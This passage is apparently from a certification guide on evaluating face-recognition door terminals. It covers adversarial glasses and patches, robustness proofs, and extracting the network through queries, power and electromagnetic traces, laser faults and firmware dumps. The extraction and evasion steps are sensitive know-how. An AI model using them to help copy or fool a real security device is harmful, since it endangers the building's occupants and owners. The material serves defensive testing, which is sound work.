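Tests of face recognition need separate success rates for impersonation, where the system accepts the attacker as someone else, and dodging, where it fails to recognise a person it should know. Dodging is also called evasion, but this section avoids that term because laws and standards also use it for adversarial examples in general. At an office door, impersonation lets a stranger in, while dodging only keeps an employee out. For a camera that looks for banned visitors, dodging is the main threat.

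The calculations also differ, because impersonation increases the similarity between the attacker's face and an enrolled one, while dodging reduces the similarity between a person and his own template. The terminal opens for any enrolled employee, so a stranger can try to impersonate the one he already resembles most. A test with five enrolled faces would therefore make the product look safer than a test with 200.

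The network that won the resilience track of the competition run by Tremoço and colleagues had these attack success rates:

| Attack | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack averaged over image sizes (SI-FGSM) | 14.00% | 6.10% |
| Gradient attack concentrated in patches (PI-FGSM) | 40.63% | 19.84% |
| Grid of black lines over the face | 71.09% | Not tested |
| Changes to the most significant bits of the pixels | 81.75% | Not tested |

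The black lines required no knowledge of any network, yet they did far more damage than the two gradient attacks. A laboratory that ran only gradient attacks would have missed this. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is generally easier than impersonation, and their results show this for three of the four networks. The fourth network performed so badly on unaltered faces that the success rates against it are a poor measure of the attacks. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often) was 39%, compared with 4% for the winner.

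A product can also look secure because it rejects too many legitimate users. In the same competition, the detector that missed the fewest altered images (0.16%) wrongly flagged 17% of the unaltered ones. Few offices would keep a terminal that rejected one employee in six, so buyers need to see clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy.

### Why weak attacks flatter a product

An attack can fail because the network resisted it or because the attack was poor. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports robust accuracy between 48.10% and 60.44%, depending on the attack, for one network trained on small photographs and attacked with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A manufacturer that ran only the weakest attack could truthfully report 60.44%.

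PGD needs a useful gradient, and some products don't provide one, often by accident. A microcontroller usually stores a network's numbers as small whole numbers, a conversion called quantisation. Because of the rounding, a slight change to the image may not change the output. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change would fool the network.

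The laboratory can get round this by attacking the original network, before the manufacturer converted it, and showing the resulting images to the device. *Enhancing TinyML Security* (Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks prepared on a powerful computer carried over to two small boards, an ESP32 and a Raspberry Pi. The terminal's manufacturer therefore has little reason to claim that rounding adds robustness. Rounding can also make a network worse, so the laboratory should always repeat the final test on the device itself.

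A random defence, such as cropping each image at random before recognition, changes the gradient every time, so an attack that uses only one gradient will often fail. The tester should average the gradient over many random crops, and should also count repeated attempts, because the attacker can try again. If an altered image gets past the random cropping 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The attempts are independent because the terminal chooses a new crop each time.

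Several cheap checks can reveal an attack that was too weak:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Run many more steps, from several random starting points | The success rate keeps rising |
| Allow very large alterations | The attack still doesn't succeed nearly every time |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | The single step works better |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | The black-box attack works better |
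| Try random alterations within the limit | They find errors that the gradient attack missed |
| Try images designed on a surrogate | They work where the direct attack failed |

A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should never do worse. If it does, its gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* runs checks of this kind before its main test, including a comparison of white-box and black-box results with a threshold of 0.15. A laboratory could use that threshold to decide when to investigate further, but even a small advantage for the black-box attack needs an explanation.

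An attack can pass all these checks without being adaptive. The winner of the face-recognition competition blurred every image before recognition, but the organisers had computed the gradient attacks on ArcFace, which had no blurring step. The 6.10% success rate is therefore that of an attacker who doesn't know about the blurring. The competition did not measure an adaptive attacker's success rate, which could be much higher.

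To build an adaptive attack, the laboratory uses the design documents to list every step between the camera and the decision. It includes each step in the optimisation, replacing any that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. If the product has a detector for altered images, the attack must fool the network and avoid triggering the detector at the same time. The laboratory should then attack the network and the detector separately. If both separate attacks succeed but the combined attack fails, the laboratory may have balanced the two goals badly.

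ETSI also warns that a manufacturer could program a device to recognise well-known adversarial images and treat them specially, as some car makers once did with emissions tests. The laboratory can prevent this by making its own images and keeping them secret until the test.

### What published defences have achieved

Much of the published research has relied on weak testing. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that combines two versions of auto-PGD with a third white-box attack and Square Attack. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

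AutoAttack became the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On its website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the organisers say they started the leaderboard because, after more than 2,000 papers, it was still unclear which defences work. They restrict which models may enter, partly to keep out those with zero gradients, and invite adaptive attacks where AutoAttack's output suggests that a model's robustness is overestimated. A laboratory should be just as careful, because AutoAttack alone is not a fair test of a product that relies on rounding, randomness or a detector.

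The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In April 2026, *Auto-ART* tested ten models from the ranking and found robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reported a higher figure, 74%, in 2024. An attacker could still fool the best models on about a quarter of the images.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The selected robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly and 27–64% under attack. An ordinary reference model classifies 99.44% of unaltered images correctly. The loss of accuracy remains substantial between models with the same architecture.

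These figures don't predict how a face-recognition terminal will perform, because the images, the task and the permitted changes all differ. They are more useful as a warning about high robustness claims. If a manufacturer claims 95% robust accuracy against small changes on a comparable task, the laboratory should suspect that the attack used in testing was too weak before it concludes that the defence works.

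### What proofs and statistics add

Attacks can reveal a network's weaknesses, but a network that resists every attack tested may still be vulnerable to others. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes other kinds of evidence. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network has a stated property.

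The evaluator describes the network as a mathematical function, then states a requirement, for example that no change of up to 2/255 to a particular photograph of a stranger raises the similarity score above 0.6. A program then tries to decide whether the requirement holds, and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is an adversarial example, which the laboratory can try on the product. An inconclusive result should not count as a pass.

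One method, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes such ranges through the network layer by layer, and if the final score stays below 0.6, no permitted change can open the door. But the ranges include combinations of values that can't occur together, so they become too wide in a deep network and the result is often inconclusive.

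A solver can avoid this by examining the cases exactly. Many networks contain neurons that switch on only when their input is positive. If 40 of them could be either on or off within the permitted changes to the network's input, the solver may have to consider up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have problems with scale.

A proof covers only the images and alterations in the requirement. It does not cover other strangers, and a proof for changes of 2/255 does not cover glasses, which can change a pixel from black to white. The evaluator must also prove the property for the arithmetic that the device uses, because a proof for the network on the developer's computer may not hold for the rounded version in the terminal.

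Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee for larger networks by changing how the product makes its decision. The product adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the votes only slightly, so a clear majority can't change. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

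> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes. If an attacker spreads the change evenly across an image of 112 by 112 pixels, the guarantee covers less than one brightness level out of 255 per pixel. Glasses that change 2,000 pixels by half the brightness range move the image a distance of about 39, which is about 60 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover them.

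Smoothing can certify large networks. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to guarantee the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. However, they placed a large noise-removing model in front of the classifier, and that model would not fit on a door terminal's microcontroller. Smoothing also takes time. If the terminal needs 0.2 seconds per image, processing 100 noisy copies would keep an employee waiting for 20 seconds. If the manufacturer leaves smoothing out of the product to save that time, the guarantee no longer applies.

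Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft. ISO/IEC's text dates from December 2025 (*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2025), and the British Standards Institution issued its version for comment in Britain on 2 February 2026 (*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2026). The draft requires organisations to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment. They can then measure how far performance drops under a disturbance, count how many tests fail, or estimate the probability that a random disturbance causes an error.

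The rule about thresholds is valuable for certification because it stops a manufacturer from choosing a limit after seeing the results. The draft also calls for testing meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as dim light with a turned head. It recommends repeating the statistical assessment when the developer changes the network's arithmetic for a particular chip, which would show whether quantisation had weakened the terminal.

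The probability estimates are less useful for judging resistance to attackers. Suppose one in ten billion random changes within the limit fools the network. A laboratory that tried a million of them would almost certainly find none, while PGD might find one within 100 steps because it uses the network's gradients to guide its search. The draft includes better methods for finding rare failures, but an attacker may still succeed even if random noise rarely fools the network.

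Another suggested measure, entropy, rates a network as more robust when its answers have higher confidence. This is misleading for adversarial examples, which can cause wrong answers with high confidence. Shah and colleagues reproduce an example in which a network labels a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The draft has only two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness. They recommend measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum alteration and list FGSM and PGD among the possible attacks, but they do not require an adaptive attack or the checks described above. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft's recommendations using FGSM alone and report a flattering result, which a certification laboratory should not accept.

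### A physical test plan for the door terminal

None of these guarantees covers a person wearing printed glasses, so the laboratory has to test the door terminal's claimed resistance at a door. Many researchers photograph the wearer with an ordinary camera and feed the picture into a network. Wang and colleagues distinguish these laboratory set-ups from tests on complete systems, such as phones that unlock by face. The laboratory must test the complete terminal, because its camera and image preparation are part of the target of evaluation.

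The claim specifies ten testers, 30 attempts each and a limit of 3 openings in 300 attempts. The other details in the plan below are one reasonable choice, and their figures are invented.

To design the items, the laboratory first enrols 50 volunteers as employees and photographs the ten testers at several angles and light levels. For each tester, it finds the enrolled faces that the network considers most similar and optimises glasses, a patch and a mask to make the tester match one of them. It prints the items, tries them on a spare terminal, compares the camera's picture with the simulation and improves the design. The plan should allow a fixed time for this, such as four weeks, because stopping after the first print would make the attack weak.

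An ordinary consumer printer should be enough to print the adversarial pattern. Researchers whose work the survey covers used models such as the Canon SELPHY CP1300 and the HP DeskJet 2677, so the printer would count as standard equipment and add nothing to the attack-potential score. Glossy paper reflects light and may hide part of the pattern from the camera, so the laboratory should try matt paper too.

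Once the designs are final, the laboratory stops changing them. Attempts from the design stage don't count towards the 300, since a tester who kept only his best ones could produce almost any success rate. The counted test then uses these settings:

| Factor | Setting |
|---|---|
| Subjects | Ten testers who are not enrolled, with a range of ages, skin tones and face shapes |
| Items | Glasses, patch and mask, made for each tester, with a second print of each |
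| Light | 200 and 1,000 lux at the face, the ends of the claimed range |
| Positions | 50 cm facing the camera; 50 cm turned 15 degrees left; 50 cm turned 15 degrees right; 30 cm facing; 80 cm facing |
| Repetitions | One attempt per combination: 3 items × 2 light levels × 5 positions = 30 per tester |
| Terminal | Certified firmware, factory settings, threshold 0.6, lockout on |

Each tester completes the five positions for one item and light level in a single session. If all five attempts fail, the terminal locks for ten minutes. With 60 sessions, the lockouts alone take about ten hours on one terminal, so the laboratory may prefer several identical ones. It should vary the order of the items and light levels so that a tester who improves during the day doesn't make the last item look the most dangerous.

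If the design stage shows that the glasses work best at 500 lux, the laboratory should replace one of the two light levels with 500 lux. An attacker can choose when to visit, so testing only the ends of the range could miss the conditions in which the attack works best.

The plan also needs controls. Each tester first tries to enter without the glasses, patch or mask, because the claim requires the terminal to reject him. He then tries plain grey versions of each. If the plain glasses open the door as often as the adversarial ones, the pattern is not the cause and the terminal has a more basic fault. Finally, the 50 enrolled volunteers try to enter normally, to check that the terminal isn't passing the test by rejecting everyone.

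The laboratory records the tester, item, print, light, position and outcome of every attempt. It should also record the similarity score, which requires a development version of the firmware. Before relying on that version, the laboratory checks that it accepts and rejects the same people as the version on sale.

Suppose the door opens three times in 300 attempts, each time for a tester wearing glasses at 200 lux. The terminal passes because the claim allows three openings. But only 50 of the attempts used glasses at that light level, so the success rate for that combination is 6%, and an intruder who knew this would choose it. The evaluation technical report should therefore break the results down by item and condition. It should also state a confidence limit, since 50 attempts are too few to determine the true rate precisely. The manufacturer's claim would have been better with a separate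 limit on openings for each item.

If the door opens more than three times, the laboratory repeats the test with items designed using a public face-recognition network, to find out whether it must also score the surrogate route. The report should include the designs, the optimisation settings, the strength checks and the failed attacks, so that the certification body can judge whether the laboratory tried hard enough.

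## Testing resistance to model extraction

The laboratory uses the network's parameters to design its adversarial glasses. An attacker has to extract those parameters, or a good copy of the network, from a terminal he has bought. The manufacturer claims that he cannot copy the network with fidelity above 70% on 2,000 difficult pairs of faces, even if he opens the housing and measures the chip. To test this claim, the laboratory tries to make such a copy, starting with the cheapest method.

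### What counts as a copy

An attacker may want a model that performs as well as the original, a model that makes the same decisions, or the original's parameters. A successful attack of each kind would refute a different security claim.

| What the attacker obtains | What the laboratory measures | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | How often the copy is right | A competitor cannot use the device to build an equally good product |
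| High fidelity | How often the copy agrees with the original, including on its mistakes | Nobody can reproduce the device's decisions |
| The parameters | How far the recovered numbers are from the original ones | The parameters stay secret |

A copy can be accurate without being faithful to the original. Suppose a terminal's network and its copy each decide 90 of 100 pairs correctly but err on different pairs. They disagree on 20 pairs, so the copy's fidelity is only 80%. That copy may be good enough for a competitor who wants to sell terminals, but a burglar who wants to know which strangers this terminal mistakes for employees needs one that makes the same errors.

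A claim about secret parameters needs careful wording, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. Doubling the constant and all the weights going into such a neuron, and halving the weights coming out, leaves the network's answers unchanged. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) note in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* that an attacker cannot recover the exact parameters from inputs and outputs alone. A claim that covered only the exact parameters could therefore still be true even if an attacker built a copy that behaves identically.

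*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining two models as functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. For the door terminal, the manufacturer could claim that nobody can build a copy whose similarity scores are within 0.01 of the terminal's on 99% of face pairs.

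### Copying a model from its answers

The easiest model to copy is a logistic regression that reports probabilities. Suppose a hospital monitor uses one to turn ten measurements into the probability that a patient has an infection. It multiplies each measurement x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p:

> p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b))

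Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion:

> ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

Each query gives one linear equation in 11 unknowns, the ten weights and b, so 11 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. If the monitor returns 0.5 when every measurement is 0, then b is 0. If it returns 0.731 when only the first measurement changes to 1, then w₁ is 1. The attacker finds the other nine weights the same way. A model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries.

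A ReLU network is harder to extract than a linear model because it follows one linear formula only until a neuron switches on or off, at which point the gradient of the output changes abruptly. In a network with one hidden layer, the change is proportional to the weights of the neuron that switched, so an attacker who measures the gradient on both sides learns those weights up to a common factor. The attacker then works out the factor's sign and, in a deeper network, uses the recovered layer to attack the next one.

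By 2020, researchers had recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters this way with roughly 3 million queries, according to figures that Coqueret and colleagues collected. At one query per second, those queries would take 34 days. The attack also needed the network's numerical output at very high precision, which few devices provide. In 2025, another group recovered 95% of the weights in each layer of a network with eight hidden layers, but still needed the network's full output scores.

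A device that returns only a label gives the attacker no gradient to measure. He can still search for the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes. While no neuron switches, the boundary is flat, so a bend in it reveals a switching point. Two results from 2025, which Coqueret and colleagues discuss in an updated version of their paper, show how far this method goes:

- One attack copied a classifier with two possible answers and 2,059 parameters, using about 5.9 million queries. The copy had 100% fidelity.
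- Another recovered the hidden layers of a network with 935,370 parameters, but not its last layer. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already recovered each earlier layer perfectly, so errors could not accumulate.

A third result from 2025 limits both, because some neurons almost never switch and the number of queries needed to find their switching points grows exponentially with the network's depth. Coqueret and colleagues add that max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, can hide the bends completely. None of the query-only attacks they list worked on a network with convolutional or pooling layers, which most image-recognition networks have.

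These attacks also need precise control of the input, and an attacker who holds a screen in front of the door terminal's camera cannot set each pixel exactly. Under the claim, however, he can connect to any component, so the laboratory should also try feeding digital images into the camera's cable.

The attacker can instead train a copy on the device's answers, which is less exact but works with any architecture. The copy's fidelity depends on the choice of images. Coqueret and colleagues trained a copy of a small image classifier with ten categories on random inputs, and it reached a fidelity of only 21.1%, about twice what guessing would give. A laboratory that also used random inputs would make the terminal look safer than it is. The laboratory should start from a public face-recognition network, use photographs of real faces, and plot fidelity against the number of queries. If fidelity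 is still rising when the time runs out, a low final figure is weak evidence that the terminal would resist an attacker with more time.

### Reading a network from the chip's emissions

The owner of a device can also measure its chip's power consumption and electromagnetic field while the network runs. Both vary slightly with the operation the chip performs and the numbers it processes. An oscilloscope records this variation as a trace.

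An attacker can use the traces to identify the layers. Different types of layer move data differently, so they leave different patterns, and on a simple processor the attacker can count the layers. A layer's duration indicates how many neurons it has. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey presented at the USENIX Security conference, describe this as the usual first step.

To find a weight, the attacker feeds the network many known inputs and guesses a value. For each input, he multiplies the guess by the input and counts the ones in the product's binary form, because the chip's power consumption often depends on that count. He then checks how closely the counts correlate with the traces. The guess with the strongest correlation is probably the true weight, and he moves on to the next weight. A small image filter with nine weights of eight bits each has 256⁹ possible combinations,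 but testing the weights one at a time takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

Horváth and colleagues found that these attacks depend heavily on the platform. Microcontrollers, graphics processors and programmable chips leak information in different ways, and a chip that performs many operations at once may hide even the number of a network's layers. In their own test on a programmable chip, filters of 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 values produced almost identical traces, with only a slight difference in timing. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a network is safe on one chip because an attack failed on another. If the manufacturer changes the terminal's microcontroller, the laboratory needs to repeat the measurements.

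The survey also shows that published attacks were far from copying whole networks. Most had recovered only the nine weights of a single filter, and small errors in one layer make the next harder to recover. Horváth and colleagues simulated such errors by adding random noise to the parameters of known networks. MobileNet, a design for small devices, needed parameters that were 99.94% accurate by their correlation measure to keep its classification accuracy above 77.8%. The best existing attacks achieved 99.75%. But DenseNet-121, which has many more layers, stayed above 80% with parameters that were only 99.7% accurate, so a manufacturer can't rely on a network's depth to protect it. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* also describes several difficulties in recovering exact parameters from a Cortex-M7, a fast microcontroller.

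### The divide-and-conquer attack

Coqueret and colleagues avoid guessing weights directly. They use electromagnetic traces only to find out whether a neuron is on or off, and calculate the weights from that:

1. Find two inputs, one that switches the neuron on and one that leaves it off.
2. Test the input halfway between them and keep the half that contains the switching point. Repeat until the point is precise enough, which takes about 40 comparisons.
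3. Collect at least as many switching points as the neuron has inputs, and solve the resulting linear equations.
4. Work out the signs of the layer's weights from the traces, then use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one.

In the attack by Coqueret and colleagues, the attacker needs to know the model's architecture but doesn't need confidence scores or a second device with known parameters. On an STM32F767 board, which has a Cortex-M7, they identified a neuron's state correctly from one trace 85.9% of the time. They calculated that a majority vote over 13 traces would raise this to 99.9%.

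Their best-known results are for complete networks. The copy of a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 parameters reached 88.4% fidelity after about 400,000 queries. The copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters reached 93.2% after about 67 million queries. Most of the loss in the MobileNet copy came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and which they had to train instead of calculate. When they substituted the original last layer, fidelity rose to 99.56%.

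However, these figures assume that one trace always identifies a neuron's state correctly. At the measured accuracy of 85.9%, only 0.2% of the switching points would be correct, because a single mistake among 40 comparisons makes a point wrong. With 13 traces per comparison, 96.1% would be correct, which leaves about 120 bad points for a neuron with 3,072 inputs. The attacker would therefore need even more traces or a way to discard bad points. Coqueret and colleagues propose a way to discard them but did not test it. The larger network's parameters also need about 6.9 MB at four bytes each, while the board has 2 MB of flash memory, so the uncompressed network could not have run from that memory.

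An attacker who can record ten traces per second would need about six days to collect 13 traces for each of 400,000 queries. The same method would take almost three years for the larger network. A small network on a cheap microcontroller is therefore at much greater risk than a large one, at least until measurements improve.

### An accelerator chip

Some devices run their network on a dedicated chip, such as Google's Edge TPU. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes an attack on this chip that a North Carolina State University team published in December 2024. The team placed an electromagnetic probe on the chip and compared the trace of the first layer with 5,000 traces they had made on an identical device. They used the best match to choose 5,000 candidates for the second layer, and continued this way through the network.

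*TPUXtract* reports tests on networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. NC State reports an accuracy of 99.91% and describes the result as a recreated model, but the attack recovers hyperparameters (the type, size and settings of each layer), not weights. The attack would refute a claim that the architecture is secret. To refute the terminal's 70% claim, the attacker would still have to train the copy or recognise the network as a public one with published weights.

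*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the Edge TPU that recovers a network's inputs. Such an attack could expose the face of the person at the door but would not copy the terminal's network, so it belongs under a separate privacy claim.

### Making the chip err

An attacker can also disturb the chip with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse and learn from the resulting errors. *SNIFF* (2020) introduced this approach to model extraction. According to Hector and colleagues, it recovers only the last layer, which is enough to copy the model if the manufacturer took a public network and retrained only that layer. A last layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs needs 640 faults and 1,280 runs.

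Hector and colleagues attack every layer with a method from cryptography, the safe-error attack. A laser can force a chosen bit to 1 as a microcontroller reads it from flash memory. Suppose a weight is 125, stored as 01111101. Forcing the first bit to 1 changes the weight to −3, which will probably change the network's output. If the output changes, the attacker learns that the bit was 0. If it stays the same, the bit may already have been 1, or the weight may not have affected the output for that input.

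Two refinements reduce this uncertainty. If a fault in a less significant bit changes the output, more significant bits that showed no effect were probably already 1. The attacker also chooses inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, since a small change in a weight then shows up in the scores. In tests on a network with 89,440 eight-bit parameters, an image classified with low confidence revealed 55,388 bits on average, compared with 1,656 for one classified with high confidence.

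With about 1,500 specially made inputs, Hector and colleagues recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits. A copy built from these bits alone had an accuracy of only 26%. After further training on 8% of the original training data, the copy had high fidelity and was nearly as accurate as the original.

The results come from software simulations, although other researchers had produced the necessary faults with real lasers. Testing all 715,520 bits with even 150 inputs would need up to 107 million faulty runs, or about four months at ten runs per second. An attacker could shorten this by moving to the next bit as soon as one affects the output. The attacker also needs to see the network's scores. The door terminal shows only a light, so the attacker would notice a fault only if the face's score were very close to the decision threshold.

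Later work has extended the subject but has not settled how laboratories should test for it. The French research organisation CEA has combined theory with laser experiments on Cortex-M microcontrollers, which its article *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* presents as groundwork for evaluation protocols. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) studies electromagnetic faults in embedded neural networks and lists recovering parameters, causing wrong answers and planting backdoors among their uses. Faults can also trigger a backdoor already in the network, as in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026).

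### Start with the files

Before it sets up an oscilloscope or a laser, the laboratory should check whether it can simply read the network. If it can, the attack is cheap in both skill and equipment, and the copy is perfect. For the door terminal, the laboratory would:

1. connect to the debug port and try to read the flash memory
2. remove any external memory chip and read it separately
3. download an update file and look for the network inside it
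4. read the working memory while the terminal recognises a face, in case the chip has decrypted the parameters there
5. check crash logs, backups and maintenance commands for further copies.

The manufacturer has given the laboratory the original parameters, so it can search each file for a sequence of them. The search has to allow for compression, because a compressed file looks almost as random as an encrypted one but offers no secrecy. If an update file is encrypted, the laboratory needs to find out where the key is stored. If every terminal contains the same key, an attacker who opens one terminal can decrypt the updates for all of them.

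If the laboratory finds the parameters, it runs the network on a computer and compares its outputs with the terminal's. A match refutes the 70% claim, and the laboratory can then reach a verdict without the more demanding attacks.

### Testing for leakage

If the files are secure, the laboratory checks whether the chip's emissions depend on the data it processes. The usual test compares two groups of traces that differ in one respect, such as the value of one input. At each moment in the trace, the evaluator calculates

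> t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

where n is the number of traces in each group and s_A and s_B are their standard deviations. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. The result depends on how many traces the laboratory records. If the averages differ by 2% of a standard deviation, t is 2.2 with 25,000 traces per group and 6.3 with 200,000. A report that the chip "passed" therefore means little without the number of traces.

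The t-test compares averages, so it can miss leakage that affects only the spread. If every measurement in one group is 5, and half the measurements in the other are 4 and half are 6, the averages are the same even though the groups are easy to tell apart. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) propose the Anderson-Darling test for such cases. It sorts the measurements from both groups into one list and checks whether the groups are evenly mixed throughout. They set its threshold at 11.18, which gives the same nominal false-alarm rate as a threshold of 4.5 in the t-test.

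Researchers tried the t-test and the Anderson-Darling test on a microcontroller that processed one neuron's 784 inputs in a random order, a defence known as shuffling. In one typical comparison, with 25,000 traces per group, the t-test detected no leakage, while the Anderson-Darling test exceeded its threshold at three points in time. The researchers then attacked the neuron's first weight with 50,000 traces. Using the two points with the strongest Anderson-Darling results, they recovered the weight's exponent, which shows that its size is between 0.0625 and 0.125. The points that the t-test ranked highest did not work as well.

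This is good evidence that the t-test alone is insufficient for a shuffled network, but the attack recovered only part of one weight, not a copy of the model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could set the input exactly. The threshold gives each test a false-alarm rate of about 6.8 in a million, but Mikulec and colleagues applied it at 108,300 moments, so even a chip without leakage would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average. The laboratory should record a second set of traces and count only the moments that exceed the threshold both times.

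The laboratory can use a positive result to decide where to aim an attack. The result doesn't refute the claim made for the terminal, because almost any unprotected chip leaks something about its data, and an attacker may not be able to use that leak to copy the model. Nor does a negative result confirm the claim, since an attacker could record more traces or combine measurements from several moments.

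### Attempting recovery and measuring the copy

The laboratory next tries to recover parameters at the moments where it found leakage. It will rarely have time to recover the whole network, so it can attack a sample of weights in the first, middle and last layers and estimate the rest. For the estimate, it adds errors of the measured size to the original parameters and calculates the fidelity of the resulting network, much as Horváth and colleagues did in their simulations.

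This estimate can be too favourable to the attacker. The laboratory can calculate the exact inputs to a middle layer from the original parameters, but an attacker has only his own imperfect copy of the earlier layers. The simulation should therefore pass the errors from each layer to the next.

If the laboratory builds a copy, it measures the copy's fidelity on the agreed pairs of faces. For example, if the copy agrees with the terminal on 1,460 of the 2,000 pairs, its fidelity is 73% and the claim is false. The laboratory should also report the public network's 60% fidelity, to show how much the attack on the terminal contributed, and the number of queries, traces and faults it used, to show how much effort the attack took.

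Parameter error is a useful second measure, but only after the laboratory has put the neurons in the same order in both models and removed differences in scaling. The largest error can also mislead. One copy that Coqueret and colleagues made had a fidelity of 99.5% even though one of its parameters was wrong by about 11, because they had trained the last layer to imitate the original's answers. Reporting the error for each layer separately would make this clear.

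### What the defences do and what they cost

Manufacturers use several defences against extraction, and each covers only some of the methods.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the memory or the update file | Queries, and measurements while the network runs | Time, memory and key management |
| Masking | Linking emissions to weights | Queries | At least twice the multiplications, plus random numbers |
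| Shuffling | Knowing when the chip uses each weight | Queries, and attacks with more traces | Time to generate a new random order for each run |
| Rate limits | Attacks that need many runs | Reading the files, or using several devices at once | Delays for users |
| Rounded outputs | Calculating parameters from scores | Label-only and physical attacks | Less information for users |
| Watermark | Denying a theft afterwards | Every way of copying | Extra training, possibly some accuracy |

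Encryption protects the parameters only until the chip uses them. It can also require repeated decryption on a small device. For example, a chip with 512 KB of working memory has to decrypt a 1 MB network in parts every time it recognises a face.

Masking splits each secret value into random parts and processes them separately, so that no single part reveals the value. This is fairly simple for multiplication but harder for ReLU, whose output depends on whether the complete sum is positive. Horváth and colleagues note that such countermeasures slow the device and take up chip area. Coqueret and colleagues suggest masking the ReLU or shuffling the order of the neurons to stop their attack, but they did not test either. Mikulec and colleagues' result is a reason to test shuffling in particular, and to use more than a t-test.

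A rate limit slows physical attacks as well as queries. The six days of recording for the shortened MobileNet would become 60 if the terminal ran its network only once a second. An attacker could get back to six days by buying ten terminals, since they all contain the same parameters. The laboratory should also check whether the lockout stops the network or only keeps the door shut. If the network continues to process every camera frame, an attacker measuring the chip can keep recording during the lockout.

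Rounding a model's output probabilities hides more from an attacker when they are close to 0 or 1 than when they are near 0.5. If the hospital monitor rounds to two decimals, an answer of 0.99 could come from any sum between 4.18 and 5.29, while an answer of 0.50 means the sum is within 0.02 of zero. An attacker who chooses inputs that give answers near 0.5 therefore loses little precision.

To watermark a network, the manufacturer trains it to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If a rival's terminal gives the same answers, this is evidence that the rival copied the network. A watermark can support a claim that the manufacturer can prove ownership. The laboratory could test that claim by checking that extracted copies keep the watermark and that unrelated networks don't show it. But the watermark doesn't stop an attacker from reading the parameters, so it can't support a claim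 that they are secret. The manufacturer should also tell the laboratory about the watermark, because a search for backdoors might find it.

### How a copy helps an attacker fool the device

An attacker with a good copy of the model can use it to design adversarial glasses almost as a white-box attacker would. He tries them at the victim's door only after they work on the copy, so the lockout hardly affects him.

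Coqueret and colleagues measured this effect on three networks. They made adversarial examples on the copies with three standard white-box attacks, and about 90% to 99% of these examples also fooled the originals. The examples were small digital images, so the rates would probably be lower for printed glasses seen through a camera. The copies also had high fidelity, between 88% and 97%.

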